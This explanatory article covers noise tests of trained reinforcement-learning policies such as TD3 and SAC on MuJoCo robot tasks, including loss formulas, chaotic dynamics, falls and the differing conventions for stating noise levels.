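# Testing reinforcement-learning control policies under action and observation noise

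## What a noise test of a trained policy is

A noise test measures how much worse a trained policy performs when its inputs or outputs contain random errors. The policy is a controller produced by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Researchers usually train the policy in a simulator and publish its score in that same simulator, where every joint reading is exact and every motor delivers the commanded torque. For a noise test, they add random errors to the trained policy's inputs or outputs and score it again without further training.

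### The control loop

Reinforcement learning treats control as a loop of short time steps. At the start of each step, the robot is in some state, which consists of the position and speed of every body part. The policy is a function, in practice a neural network whose weights are adjusted during training, that computes an action from an observation. The observation is a list of numbers that describes all or part of the state, and the action here is a list of motor torques. The simulator applies the torques, computes the next state and issues a reward, a number that scores the step. An episode runs from a starting pose until the robot falls or reaches a step limit, and the return is the sum of the rewards over that episode. Training algorithms usually maximize a discounted sum, in which later rewards count for slightly less, but test scores are plain sums.

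### The robots

MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact) is a physics engine for jointed bodies that touch the ground and each other. Gymnasium, a library that gives reinforcement-learning environments a common programming interface, includes eleven robot tasks built on MuJoCo. The library's paper, *Gymnasium* (2024), attributes the tasks' popularity as benchmarks to their many dimensions, nonlinear dynamics and need for precise control.

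Five of the eleven matter here, all of them walking or running tasks from Gymnasium. *Hopper* is a two-dimensional, one-legged figure that hops, and *Walker2D* adds a second leg. *Half Cheetah* is a two-dimensional runner with one front and one back leg, *Ant* is a four-legged body in three dimensions, and *Humanoid* has a torso, two arms and two legs. In all five, the reward rises with forward speed and falls with the size of the torques. All except *Half Cheetah* also give a fixed bonus for each step the robot stays up and end the episode if it falls.

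| Task (version 5) | Torques per action | Numbers per observation | Time between actions | Full episode of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 11 | 0.008 s | 8 s |
| Walker2d | 6 | 17 | 0.008 s | 8 s |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 17 | 0.05 s | 50 s |
| Ant | 8 | 105 | 0.05 s | 50 s |
| Humanoid | 17 | 348 | 0.015 s | 15 s |

Hopper's reward formula gives a policy 1,000 points for staying up through all 1,000 steps, so a return of 3,500 from such a policy implies an average speed of about 2.5 metres per second. For the three flat robots, the observation is a list of positions and velocities, without the horizontal position. Ant's observation has 105 numbers, 78 of which are contact forces that version 4 of the task omitted by default. Adding noise to Ant's whole observation is therefore quite a different test on the two versions.

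### How TD3 and SAC train a policy

*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced TD3, or twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient. Its policy is deterministic, so the same observation always produces the same action. TD3 also trains a critic, Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterward.

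Learning alternates between the two networks. To improve the critic, the algorithm samples stored past steps and moves Q(s, a) toward the reward that followed plus the critic's own discounted estimate for the next state. To improve the policy, it adjusts the policy's weights to raise Q.

The weak point is that the policy climbs the critic's errors as readily as its correct estimates. If the critic overrates some action, the policy moves toward that action, and the inflated value then enters the next round of targets. TD3 adds three corrections to an older algorithm of the same design, DDPG:

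- It trains two critics and builds the target from the lower of their two estimates, which holds overestimation down.
- It updates the policy once for every two critic updates, so that the policy follows an estimate that has had some time to settle.
- It adds a small random number to the next action when computing the target, so that the critic learns the value of a small neighbourhood of actions and a single sharp, false peak counts for less.

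Written out, the target is

y = r + γ · min( Q₁′(s′, ã), Q₂′(s′, ã) ), with ã = π′(s′) + clipped noise.

Here r is the reward, γ the discount factor and s′ the next state. The primes on Q and π mark slowly updated copies of the networks, which keep the target steady.

*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) introduced soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns a stochastic policy instead. The network outputs a bell curve over actions, and the training objective adds a bonus to the reward for keeping that curve wide. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) later added a way to tune the bonus's weight automatically. For evaluation, SAC's developers turn off the randomness and execute the mean action, so an SAC policy can be tested under noise in the same way as a TD3 policy.

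Training depends heavily on chance. A random number generator sets the initial weights, exploratory actions and starting poses, so identical code produces a different policy when the seed changes. "Training seed" here means one complete, independent training run. Fujimoto and colleagues trained on ten seeds per task, for one million steps each, and scored each policy by its average return over ten episodes. On Hopper the peak average return was 3,564, with a standard deviation of 115 across the ten runs. On Ant it was 4,372, with a standard deviation of 1,000, so two Ant policies trained the same way can easily differ by a quarter even without added noise.

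### The test in two equations

Noise can enter the loop at two points. Under observation noise, the policy computes

a = π(s + η)

where s is the correct observation and η is a fresh random error at every step. Under action noise, the input to the policy is correct and the simulator executes

clip(a + ε)

in place of a. The error ε is again fresh at every step, and clipping cuts back any torque beyond the motor's limit. In the most common version both errors are Gaussian with mean zero, and their standard deviation σ is the noise level. A tester normally sets one of the two to zero in order to study the other alone. All weights of π stay frozen throughout, so the policy cannot adapt. The mean return at σ = 0 is the clean return, and a plot of mean return against σ is the noise curve.

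The two channels look alike on paper, but they create different problems. With action noise the policy still has correct information, and the environment has become less predictable. A given command used to lead to one next state; now it leads to a spread of them, with probabilities

P_σ(s′ | s, a) = average over ε of P(s′ | s, clip(a + ε)).

This is still an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The current state contains all the information a controller needs to choose good actions, and one could in principle train a policy directly for the noisy environment.

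Observation noise obscures the state without changing the physics. One pose can produce many different readings, and two different poses can produce the same reading. A good controller would combine successive readings, because independent errors tend to average out over time. The usual TD3 policy cannot do this, since it maps a single observation to an action. Stable-Baselines3's *TD3*, a widely used implementation, does not support recurrent policies, which carry memory from step to step.

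Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) describe the same split more formally in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. They assign each part of a time step its own mechanism and classify a test by the mechanism it changes. Observation noise changes the observation mechanism, the rule that turns a state into a reading. The classification of action noise depends on what a means. If a is the torque the policy commanded, the noise belongs to the transition dynamics, as in the formula above. If a is the torque the motors executed, as Wibowo and colleagues define it, the noise belongs to what they call policy implementation. The robot moves the same way under either definition, but the same test can be classified differently in different papers.

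*Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* (2025) used the plain version of this test. It ran the final policies from ten training seeds, for both a modified TD3 and ordinary TD3, under rising levels of Gaussian noise on their actions. Ordinary TD3 was the baseline, the reference method trained and tested under the same conditions to measure what the modification adds.

Other papers use different procedures. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) trained without noise, then tested on Hopper and a simple pendulum task with uniform noise between −ε and ε added to the actions. It measured how often the agent stayed within its constraints over 100 episodes, rather than return. *DR-SAC* (2025) tested both action and observation noise. Either the motors executed a completely random action with some set probability, or the state readings carried zero-mean noise, tested at several standard deviations.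 Some runs used Cauchy noise, which occasionally produces an enormous error. "Robust to action noise" can thus refer to small errors at every step or to rare steps on which the policy has no control.

### Exploration noise, smoothing noise and evaluation noise

TD3 uses random numbers in two places during training, and neither of them is a noise test.

The algorithm adds exploration noise to the actions it executes while gathering training data. Without it, a deterministic policy would try too narrow a range of actions for the algorithm to learn much. Fujimoto and colleagues drew the noise from N(0, 0.1), after 10,000 steps of purely random actions on HalfCheetah and Ant and 1,000 on the other tasks. OpenAI's tutorial *Twin Delayed DDPG* states that 0.1 is the standard deviation and that no noise is added at test time. An exploration step and a step of an action-noise test at σ = 0.1 both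 execute π(s) + ε, but during exploration the algorithm also stores the noisy action and its result and learns from them.

Smoothing noise is the random number in TD3's target, the ã in the formula above. By default it is drawn from N(0, 0.2) and clipped to the range from −0.5 to 0.5. It affects only what the critic learns and is never added to the motor commands. Fujimoto and colleagues note that the critic then estimates the value of a slightly noisy policy, which might favour actions that tolerate disturbance. Experiments are needed to determine whether the noise protects the finished policy.

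Evaluation noise comes in after training has ended. The tester adds it from outside, chooses its size, and no network learns from it.

In the literature, "action noise" very often means exploration noise, as it does in *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2022). They varied the type and scale of the noise during training and measured what the policies learned. One of their tasks was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They compared Gaussian noise with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, whose successive values are correlated. The two earned almost the same return (about −30) when the noise alone drove the car, without a trained policy. But training with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise solved the task, while training with Gaussian noise failed. This result is about how to find a good policy and doesn't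 show how a finished policy copes with faulty motors.

Confusing training noise with test noise can also spoil an experiment. In Stable-Baselines3, the noise setting is an argument to the training algorithm. The library's example code trains a policy with the noise set to 0.1, saves it, reloads it and runs it without noise. Someone who raises that argument to run a noise test therefore trains a different policy and evaluates it without noise.

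### Why people run the test

Real joint sensors have errors, and real motors deliver only roughly the commanded torque. The clean return is measured without either fault, and the standard tasks add very little disturbance. According to Gymnasium's *MuJoCo* overview page, their randomness lies in the initial state. On Hopper, each starting coordinate differs from its fixed value by at most 0.005. After that, the physics runs undisturbed and a deterministic policy adds no randomness, so the policy never has to recover from an error it did not cause. Averaging over more clean episodes does not change that.

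Some high scores may also be fragile. Fujimoto and colleagues warn that deterministic policies can overfit to narrow peaks in the critic's estimate. A policy that has overfit in this way may score well only when every torque is exact.

In *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control*, Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang (2026) point out that learned controllers for underwater vehicles usually train on one physics model and then run on another, and that their published tracking performance does not always describe how they will behave outside the training environment. Checking the effect of mismatched physics takes a second simulator or a real vehicle. Sensor and motor error is a simpler mismatch, which a tester can add in a few lines of code around a saved policy, with no retraining or hardware. Even so, none of the selected studies that Wibowo and colleagues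 mapped tested a change in the observation mechanism or in policy implementation.

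## How noise turns into lost return

Noise lowers the return in two stages. First, an error makes the robot execute a slightly worse action than it would have with correct readings and perfect motors. Second, this leaves the robot in a slightly different state, from which the policy either steers it back to its usual motion or lets it drift further away. A little calculus is enough to analyze the first stage. The second depends on how the policy and the physics interact over hundreds of steps, during which small errors can grow until the robot falls.

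### The cost of a single noisy step

Let Q(s, a) be the true value of action a in state s under the clean policy, the quantity that TD3's critic estimates. For a small error ε in the action,

Q(s, a + ε) ≈ Q(s, a) + gᵀε − ½ εᵀBε.

Here g is the slope of Q in the action, and B is the negative of its second derivative, a square matrix with one row per motor. At an action that maximizes Q the slope is zero, and B measures how steeply the value drops away on all sides. If every motor has an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average of εᵀBε is σ² tr(B), where the trace tr adds up the diagonal entries. The expected loss from action noise is therefore about

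½σ² tr(B).

Doubling the noise level quadruples this loss. Each motor adds to the loss, so at equal curvature Humanoid, with 17 torques, loses more than Hopper, with three. The slope term would average out even away from the maximum, because the errors have mean zero. Near a torque limit, the errors no longer have mean zero, because clipping removes errors on one side only.

An exact version exists for larger errors. In *Smoothed Action Value Functions for Learning Gaussian Policies*, Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2018) define a smoothed Q, the average of Q over a Gaussian distribution of actions centred on a. They prove that its derivative with respect to the covariance is half its second derivative in the action. So as σ grows, the loss grows at a rate set by the curvature of the smoothed Q. At a narrow spike in Q, the loss grows quickly at first, then increases little once the noise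 is wider than the spike.

Observation noise reaches the action through the policy. For a small reading error η,

π(s + η) ≈ π(s) + Jη,

where J, the policy's Jacobian, lists how much each torque changes per unit change in each observed number. It is the precise form of policy sensitivity. The action error is now Jη instead of ε, and near a maximum of Q the expected loss becomes

½σ² tr(JᵀBJ),

with σ in the units of the observation. J enters twice, so a policy that reacts twice as strongly to its readings loses four times as much.

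Training determines J as well, because the policy climbs the critic. Suppose that it reaches the peak in every state, so that the slope g is always zero there. If the state shifts by a small amount ds, the slope at the old action changes by C ds, where C is the mixed derivative of Q in state and action. To bring the slope back to zero, the action has to move by da with B da = C ds. Hence

J = B⁻¹C.

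Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, prove this with the implicit function theorem. Putting it into the previous formula gives an observation-noise cost of

½σ² tr(CᵀB⁻¹C).

*POISE* (2026), a paper on training smoother policies, shows that a robot loses ½uᵀB⁻¹u of critic value if it keeps its old action after the state has moved, where u is the change in slope. A noisy reading has the same effect, since the robot executes an action that suits a neighbouring state. Setting u = Cη and averaging over the noise gives the same expression as above.

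### Flat critics and sharp critics

With one motor and one observed number, B and C are single numbers b and c. Action noise lowers return by ½σ²b per step, and observation noise lowers it by ½σ²c²/b. If c = 2 and σ = 0.1 for both channels, a policy with a flat critic (b = 1) loses 0.005 per step to action noise and 0.02 to observation noise. With a sharp critic (b = 4), it loses 0.02 to action noise and 0.005 to observation noise.

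Where Q hardly changes with the action, a torque error loses little return, but a slight tilt of the Q surface moves its maximum a long way. A policy that follows the maximum will therefore change its action sharply in response to small errors in its observations. Lee and colleagues show that if the mixed derivative of Q in state and action never exceeds M and its curvature in the action never drops below μ, the greedy action changes by at most M/μ per unit of state. Smoothing a critic by flattening it lowers both M and μ, so it can make the policy more sensitive.

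With several motors, the curvature also differs by direction. *POISE* measured the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature in ordinary TD3 critics, at states where all curvatures were positive. The median ratio was 8.1 on Hopper, 15.7 on Ant and 26.8 on Walker2d. On Walker2d, the return lost to two observation errors that change the slope by the same amount can therefore differ by a factor of about 27, depending on whether the change is along the flattest or the most curved direction.

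### A controller with one adjustable number

A system with a single state variable shows all of this without a neural network. Let x be the distance from a target, and let each step earn a reward of −x². The controller reads x with an error η, commands a correction proportional to the reading, and the motor adds an error ε:

x′ = x + u, with u = −k(x + η) + ε.

Substituting gives x′ = (1 − k)x − kη + ε. The gain k is the policy's only parameter, and its sensitivity is |J| = k. The errors are independent of x, so the variance v of x settles where v = (1 − k)²v + k²σ_o² + σ_a², which means

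v = (k²σ_o² + σ_a²) / (1 − (1 − k)²).

With this reward, v is also the average loss per step. The table shows results with each noise level set to 0.1 in turn, and then with both set to 0.1. The clean cost is the sum of x² over a noise-free episode that starts at x = 1.

| Gain k | Clean cost | Variance, action noise | Variance, observation noise | Variance, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.0133 | 0.0033 | 0.0167 |
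| 0.618 | 1.17 | 0.0117 | 0.0045 | 0.0162 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.0133 | 0.0300 | 0.0433 |

A controller with gain 0.5 covers half the distance to the target at each step, while one with gain 1.5 overshoots by half that distance. A clean evaluation or an action-noise test would not tell them apart, because their clean costs and their losses under action noise are identical. Under observation noise, the second controller's loss is nine times the first's.

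The best gain also depends on the noise. Without noise it is k = 1, which reaches the target in one step. With action and observation errors both at 0.1, it is about 0.618, which corrects only part of the measured error because the readings are unreliable. Training in a noise-free simulator does not favor this lower gain.

For gain k, the curvature of Q is B = 2/(k(2 − k)), and the formulas for a single noisy step, ½σ²B and ½σ²k²B, exactly match the action-noise and observation-noise columns. The expression ½σ²C²/B is correct only at k = 1. For k = 0.5 and k = 1.5 it gives 0.0133, while the true values are 0.0033 and 0.03 respectively, because neither controller chooses the action that maximizes its own Q. The formulas with B and J therefore require only a good quadratic fit, while the one with C also requires a policy whose actions maximize its own Q.

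### Trained critics rarely meet the conditions

*POISE* tested how often those conditions hold. It trained ordinary TD3 with five seeds per task and examined the states the policies visited in test episodes. At each state it searched the critic for the nearest peak, then checked whether the curvature there was positive in every direction, whether the peak lay inside the torque limits, and whether it moved continuously to the next step without jumping to another peak. Reacher, a simulated arm with two motors, is included for contrast. Actions range from −1 to 1.

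| Ordinary TD3 critics | Reacher | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States where curvature is not positive in every direction | 0% | 75% | 82% | 82% |
| Actions close to a torque limit (beyond ±0.95) | 0% | 24% | 31% | 3% |
| Typical distance from the executed action to the critic's peak | 0.01 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| States that meet all conditions | 81% | 1% | 0% | 2% |

The theory fits the arm, where the policy sits almost exactly at the peak, but it applies almost nowhere on the walking robots. Lee and colleagues report similar curvature figures from their own training runs, where the critic had the required shape in 26% of visited states on Hopper, 17% on Ant and 14% on Walker2d. They also say that policies rarely push their actions to the limits, but the saturation rates on Hopper and Walker2d contradict this.

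The critic's surface is irregular. When *POISE* plotted the critic along the main direction of the executed actions, the ordinary critics had several ridges, and the highest point jumped from one ridge to another between consecutive steps. Lee and colleagues found that the critic's slopes at neighbouring time steps pointed in opposing directions in 36% of cases on Ant and 17% on Hopper.

Where the conditions held, the formula was accurate. The critic value lost by keeping an old action was 0.98 times the predicted ½uᵀB⁻¹u on Hopper and 1.14 times on Ant. Walker2d had fewer than ten suitable states, too few to test. But the formula holds in only one state out of fifty, so it cannot predict a noise curve.

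The weakest part of the theory is the division by the curvature, B. *POISE* tested two predictors of how far the executed action moved from one step to the next, using 150 critics from ordinary TD3 and four smoothing methods. The raw change in slope had a mean rank correlation of 0.64 with that movement. Dividing by the curvature, as the theory requires, lowered the correlation to 0.60.

These measurements are an imperfect guide to lost return for two more reasons. First, they describe the learned critic, which only estimates the true Q that determines how much return the robot loses. Second, they depend on the networks' activation functions. Many critics use ReLU units, which make Q piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and its slope changes only where the linear pieces meet. *Expected Policy Gradients* (2017) suggests measuring the curvature of such a critic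 by sampling actions around the policy's choice and fitting a quadratic to the resulting Q values. Lee and colleagues and *POISE* instead trained every network with a smooth activation function, so their numbers may not carry over exactly to a standard TD3 agent.

The policy's sensitivity to its readings amplifies observation noise, and the curvature of the return with respect to the action amplifies the effect of action noise. For small errors, the return lost to each kind of noise should grow with the square of σ. These predictions are qualitative, so the size of each loss has to be measured by running the test.

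### From one step to a whole episode

The average return lost to noise exactly equals the sum of the losses at every step the noisy robot takes, averaged over many runs. The loss at each step is the clean policy's Q-value for its own action in that state minus its Q-value for the erroneous action.

Q covers all future steps, so the curvature B already includes the later effects of an error. In the one-variable system, B is 2 at k = 1 and 10.5 at k = 1.9, where an error shrinks by only a tenth per step and so keeps reducing the return for longer. The sum is also taken over the states the robot visits under noise, which may be far from those of a clean run. If noise pushes the robot into postures it seldom met in training, the policy may be poor there and the curvature much larger.

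How much return is lost then depends on whether errors die out. In the one-variable system, each step multiplies an existing error by 1 − k, so the error shrinks when the gain k is between 0 and 2. At k = 2.1 its size grows by 10% per step, and a deviation of 0.0001 reaches 1 after 97 steps.

The maximal Lyapunov exponent generalizes this growth rate to systems with many variables. Start two copies of the robot in almost the same state, s₀ and ŝ₀, run the same policy on both, and measure how fast they separate:

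λ₁ = lim (1/t) · ln( |s_t − ŝ_t| / |s₀ − ŝ₀| ),

in the limit of a vanishing initial gap and a long time t. The gap then behaves roughly like e^(λ₁t). A negative exponent means that the two copies converge, and a positive one means that they separate exponentially. For the one-variable system λ₁ = ln|1 − k|, which is −0.69 at k = 0.5 and +0.095 at k = 2.1.

A system with n state variables has n such exponents, one for each independent direction of stretching or shrinking. If the largest, λ₁, is positive and the sum of all n is negative, the system is chaotic, meaning that neighbouring paths separate exponentially but stay inside a bounded region. The motion follows fixed rules but is unpredictable in practice because nobody can measure the starting state exactly. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, describe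 1/λ₁, the Lyapunov time, as the horizon beyond which forecasts of the state become effectively meaningless.

### Trained policies can be chaotic

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents for policies trained on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated control problems with 1,000-step episodes and a reward of at most 1 point per step. On each task they trained SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 with three seeds each. Dreamer V3 learns a model of its environment and trains the policy on the model's predictions. They also included a controller that applies no torque.

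For each policy, they took 20 starting states and applied displacements of size 10⁻⁴ to each, one for every state variable. They followed the displacements for 1,000 steps, rescaling them and making them perpendicular again every ten steps. Otherwise, all the displacements would grow too large and line up with the fastest-growing direction. The average logarithm of the growth between rescalings gives the exponents.

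The passive controller's largest exponent was zero on every task, so any growth or decay of errors came from the trained policy. SAC and TD3 were stable on the three simple tasks: moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging the pole up. Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic on those tasks, with exponents between 0.015 and 0.033. All three algorithms produced chaos on the four harder tasks, in which a two-legged walker stands, walks or runs and a cheetah runs. Dreamer V3's exponents on these ranged from 0.034 for the cheetah to 0.169 for the standing walker.

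The exponent for Dreamer V3 on the walking task is 0.161, so an error triples in about seven steps and grows ten-thousandfold in 57. Young and Pugeault show this effect with a SAC policy on the same task. They started the walker several times from one pose, changing only the torso's angle, by up to 0.0005 degrees in either direction. The runs looked alike for about 50 steps and then diverged, and their total rewards differed considerably.

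The likely cause is that the reward leaves part of the motion free. On the simple tasks, the reward is high only near one fixed configuration, so a good policy must correct any deviation from it. *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) points out that the reward for a walking humanoid constrains only the height, angle and speed of the torso. Errors in the arms and legs can therefore grow without lowering the reward until they disturb the torso.

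The newer measurements cover SAC and PPO, another standard algorithm, on walker and humanoid tasks, with three seeds and 100 starting states per policy. SAC's exponents were between 0.04 and 0.08 on the walker and reached 0.21 on the running humanoid. PPO's humanoid exponents were all below 0.012, but its returns there were below 85 out of 1,000, so it had hardly learned the tasks. The exponent is informative only for a policy that can perform its task, because a robot lying still on the ground would also have a low one.

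A trained robot's motion can be stable rather than chaotic. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) trained a small network to make a one-legged hopper stand. Before training, small changes to the network's weights changed the return erratically. After 100 rounds of training, the return varied smoothly with the weights near the trained policy, and the hopper's motion was stable.

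### Chaos and the average return

A policy can have a positive exponent and still earn a high return. In the 2026 experiments, the SAC policies on the walking task had an exponent of 0.066 and an average return of 976 out of 1,000. When two walkers are out of step, their states are far apart, but they earn the same reward.

Rudd-Jones and colleagues explain why averages can hold steady while single runs do not. Their example is the logistic map, a one-line formula that generates chaotic sequences. Two sequences that start from nearly the same value soon become unrelated, but the histograms of their values converge to the same shape. Similarly, a walker under noise may take an unpredictable path and still spend its time in the same range of gaits. Their proof that the distribution of returns varies smoothly with the state assumes that the distribution of next states also varies smoothly, and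 smoothly enough to outweigh the chaotic growth of small differences. They acknowledge that a deterministic, fully observed simulator does not meet this condition.

For single runs the outlook is worse. Let K_f be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the gap between two states, and K_R the largest change in reward per unit of state. Rudd-Jones and colleagues bound the change in return per unit change in the starting state by

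K_R · (1 + γK_f + (γK_f)² + … ),

with one term for each step of the episode. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and K_f = 0.9, the sum never exceeds 9.2. With K_f = 1.07 it is about 5,300 after 100 steps and 1.7 million after 200. Rewards have upper limits, so the actual change is far smaller, but the bound no longer guarantees anything.

Chaos also makes the quadratic formulas unreliable. Young and Pugeault cite a result by Wang, Herbert and Gao that the return can be a fractal function, rough at every scale, once λ₁ exceeds −ln γ. For γ = 0.99 the threshold is 0.01, and most of the exponents above exceed it. Near the peak of a smooth surface, making the noise ten times smaller makes the loss a hundred times smaller. On a fractal surface with λ₁ = 0.066, the same reduction in noise shrinks the guaranteed bound on the change in return by only about 30%. Averaging over Gaussian noise restores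 a smooth surface, as in the result of Nachum and colleagues, but the curvature of that surface depends on σ, so the clean policy's curvature is then a poor guide to the loss.

### Falling

The largest losses occur when the robot falls, because the episode ends and all later rewards are lost. A Hopper policy with a clean return of 3,500 over 1,000 steps earns about 3.5 points per step. If an error makes it fall at step 200, the return is about 700. The same error at a safer moment in the stride might reduce the return by a fraction of a point.

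The one-variable system shows what such a rule does to a noise curve. Keep the gain at k = 0.5 with observation noise only, pay a fixed reward per step, and end the episode as soon as |x| exceeds 0.5. If each step counts as an independent draw, which is slightly pessimistic, the figures are:

| Observation noise σ | Standard deviation of x | Chance of crossing the limit, per step | Expected share of a 1,000-step episode |
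|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.058 | practically zero | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.115 | 1 in 67,000 | 99% |
| 0.3 | 0.173 | 1 in 260 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0.231 | 1 in 33 | 3% |

The variance of x grows smoothly with the noise, but the return stays flat and then collapses between σ = 0.2 and σ = 0.3. A policy can therefore look robust at one noise level and fail at the next. Curvature measured at the states the policy usually visits without noise doesn't predict the collapse, which occurs outside the region where the quadratic approximation fits.

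Trained robots fail in the same abrupt way. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, studied TD3, SAC and PPO policies in the physics simulator Brax. For each of 600 policies from different stages of training, they made 1,000 random versions of a single further training update and recorded the return after each one. The simulator was deterministic, so the small change in the weights was the only source of variation. For many policies, some of the updates, up to roughly one in ten, cut the return to less than half its most common value. Policies with the same average return differed greatly in how often this happened.

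One experiment paired successful and failing runs of policies made by slightly changing the weights of the same TD3 policy. In nearly every pair, the two robots collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a sudden misstep. On Walker2d, the misstep ended the episode. HalfCheetah has no rule that ends the episode early, so the robot got stuck in a posture that earned almost nothing, although it sometimes recovered and resumed running. A changed weight shifts the action in the same direction whenever the robot returns to a state, whereas test noise is fresh at every step. The experiment therefore shows how a small error becomes a fall, but not how often test noise would cause one.

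How close a policy is to that edge depends on the robot. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) repeated the measurement for PPO in Brax, with ten training seeds per task. The standard deviation of the return after one small update was 106 points on Ant, 234 on Hopper, 265 on HalfCheetah and 799 on Walker2d.

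## Choosing and stating the noise level

The horizontal axis of a noise curve shows the noise level, but researchers measure that level in several ways. Two teams can both test at "noise 0.1" yet add errors whose typical sizes differ by a factor of five. Readers can compare two curves only if both come with a full description of the noise.

### Five meanings of the same number

Many researchers state the noise level as a standard deviation. For example, *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu et al., 2025) adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation between 0.02 and 0.1 to the observations in eight DeepMind Control Suite tasks.

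In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays*, Karamzade, Kim and colleagues (2025) added Gaussian noise to HalfCheetah's actions and stated its level as a variance, from 0.2 to 1. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.45 to 1. At the highest noise level, the typical error was as large as the largest action the policy can command.

A third convention is to state the noise level as a bound. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) drew each action error uniformly from −ε to ε, giving a standard deviation of ε/√3. They also ran a harsher version in which every error was either −ε or +ε, giving a standard deviation of ε. Ordinary TD3 had a return of 5,447 on Ant in the first version and 4,656 in the second, so the bound alone does not fully describe the test.

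The noise level can also be a probability. In *CDRL*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a version of Pong whose only actions are up, down and stay. Their action noise, from 0 to 0.30, is the probability that a random action replaces the chosen one. Discrete actions have no σ, but the same rule can be applied to a continuous action a with limits of ±1. If a value drawn uniformly from that range replaces a with probability p, the root-mean-square error is √(p(a² + 1/3)). This error grows as a moves away from zero, because a random replacement is further, on average, from an extreme command than from a central one.

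Finally, the noise level can be stated as a share of the signal. Paris, Beneddine and Dandois (2020), in *Robust flow control and optimal sensor placement using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a policy to reduce the drag on a cylinder in a simulated flow, using pressure sensors in its wake. They set the standard deviation of the noise to σ times the average sensor reading.

The table converts a stated level of 0.1 to the root-mean-square error, which equals the standard deviation when the errors average zero.

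| What 0.1 stands for | Example | Typical size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | You and colleagues, observations | 0.1 |
| Variance | Karamzade and colleagues, actions | 0.32 |
| Uniform bound | Nie and colleagues, actions | 0.058 |
| Probability of a random action | Zhang and colleagues, Pong | 0.18 (a = 0) to 0.37 (a = ±1), if the action were continuous |
| Share of the average reading | Paris and colleagues, pressures | 0.1 × average pressure |

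The notation N(0, 0.1) does not show whether 0.1 is a variance or a standard deviation. Textbooks use the variance, but the TD3 paper uses the standard deviation. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that adds disturbances to more than sixty tasks, writes the noise as N(μ, σ) and calls σ the variance. NumPy, the Python library that usually generates the noise, expects a standard deviation in that position. Readers often have to check the code to find the true noise level.

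When noise affects only some steps, a test needs to state both σ and the noise rate p, the chance that a given step receives any noise. *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning* (Khraishi and Okhrati, 2023) sets the two separately. It adds noise during training and scores the policies without it, but the same definitions work for a test. The root-mean-square error over all steps is σ√p, so it is 0.1 both for noise with σ = 0.1 at every step and for noise with σ = 1 at one step in a hundred. With the second kind, most steps have no noise, but the robot receives about ten large jolts in a full episode.

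The shape of the distribution matters for the same reason. A Gaussian error exceeds two standard deviations about 5% of the time, while a uniform error never exceeds 1.73 standard deviations. Two tests with the same σ may therefore give different results if one large error can cause a fall.

### Which channel and which numbers

A tester first decides whether to add noise to the observations, the actions or both. Testing each separately shows which kind of noise a policy is vulnerable to, and a combined test can follow. Gu and colleagues also allow noise on the reward, which matters during training. In a test, the reward should stay free of noise, because a frozen policy never uses it and the noise would only make the score less precise.

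The next choice is which observation entries receive noise. *Quantification before Selection* (Xu, Ma and Li, 2022) tested its proposed training method, active dynamics preference, on Hopper and Walker with observation noise of σ = 0.1 to 1.0, applied only to velocities. Six of Hopper's 11 observed numbers are velocities, which the environment clips to ±10. The other five are the torso's height and four angles. Noise of σ = 1 is a tenth of the largest possible velocity reading, but five times the torso angle at which the episode ends. Results for σ = 1.0 on velocities therefore don't show how the same policy would handle σ = 1.0 on every reading.

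The number of disturbed entries also matters, because the length of the error vector grows with the square root of that number when each entry gets an independent error. At σ = 0.1, the length is about 0.33 for Hopper's 11 observation entries and 1.9 for Humanoid's 348. For Ant, it is 0.52 with the older 27-entry observation and 1.0 with the 105-entry observation of version 5.

### Action ranges and termination rules

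An action noise of 0.1 is meaningful only relative to the largest allowed action. Gymnasium's documentation gives the action limits and the conditions that end an episode early. The table lists the main limits and conditions for version 5.

| Task | Action limits | σ = 0.1 as a share of the limit | The episode ends early if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | ±1 | 10% | the torso sinks below 0.7 m or tilts by more than 0.2 rad |
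| Walker2d | ±1 | 10% | the torso's height leaves 0.8–2.0 m or it tilts by more than 1 rad |
| HalfCheetah | ±1 | 10% | never |
| Ant | ±1 | 10% | the torso's height leaves 0.2–1.0 m |
| Humanoid | ±0.4 | 25% | the torso's height leaves 1.0–2.0 m |

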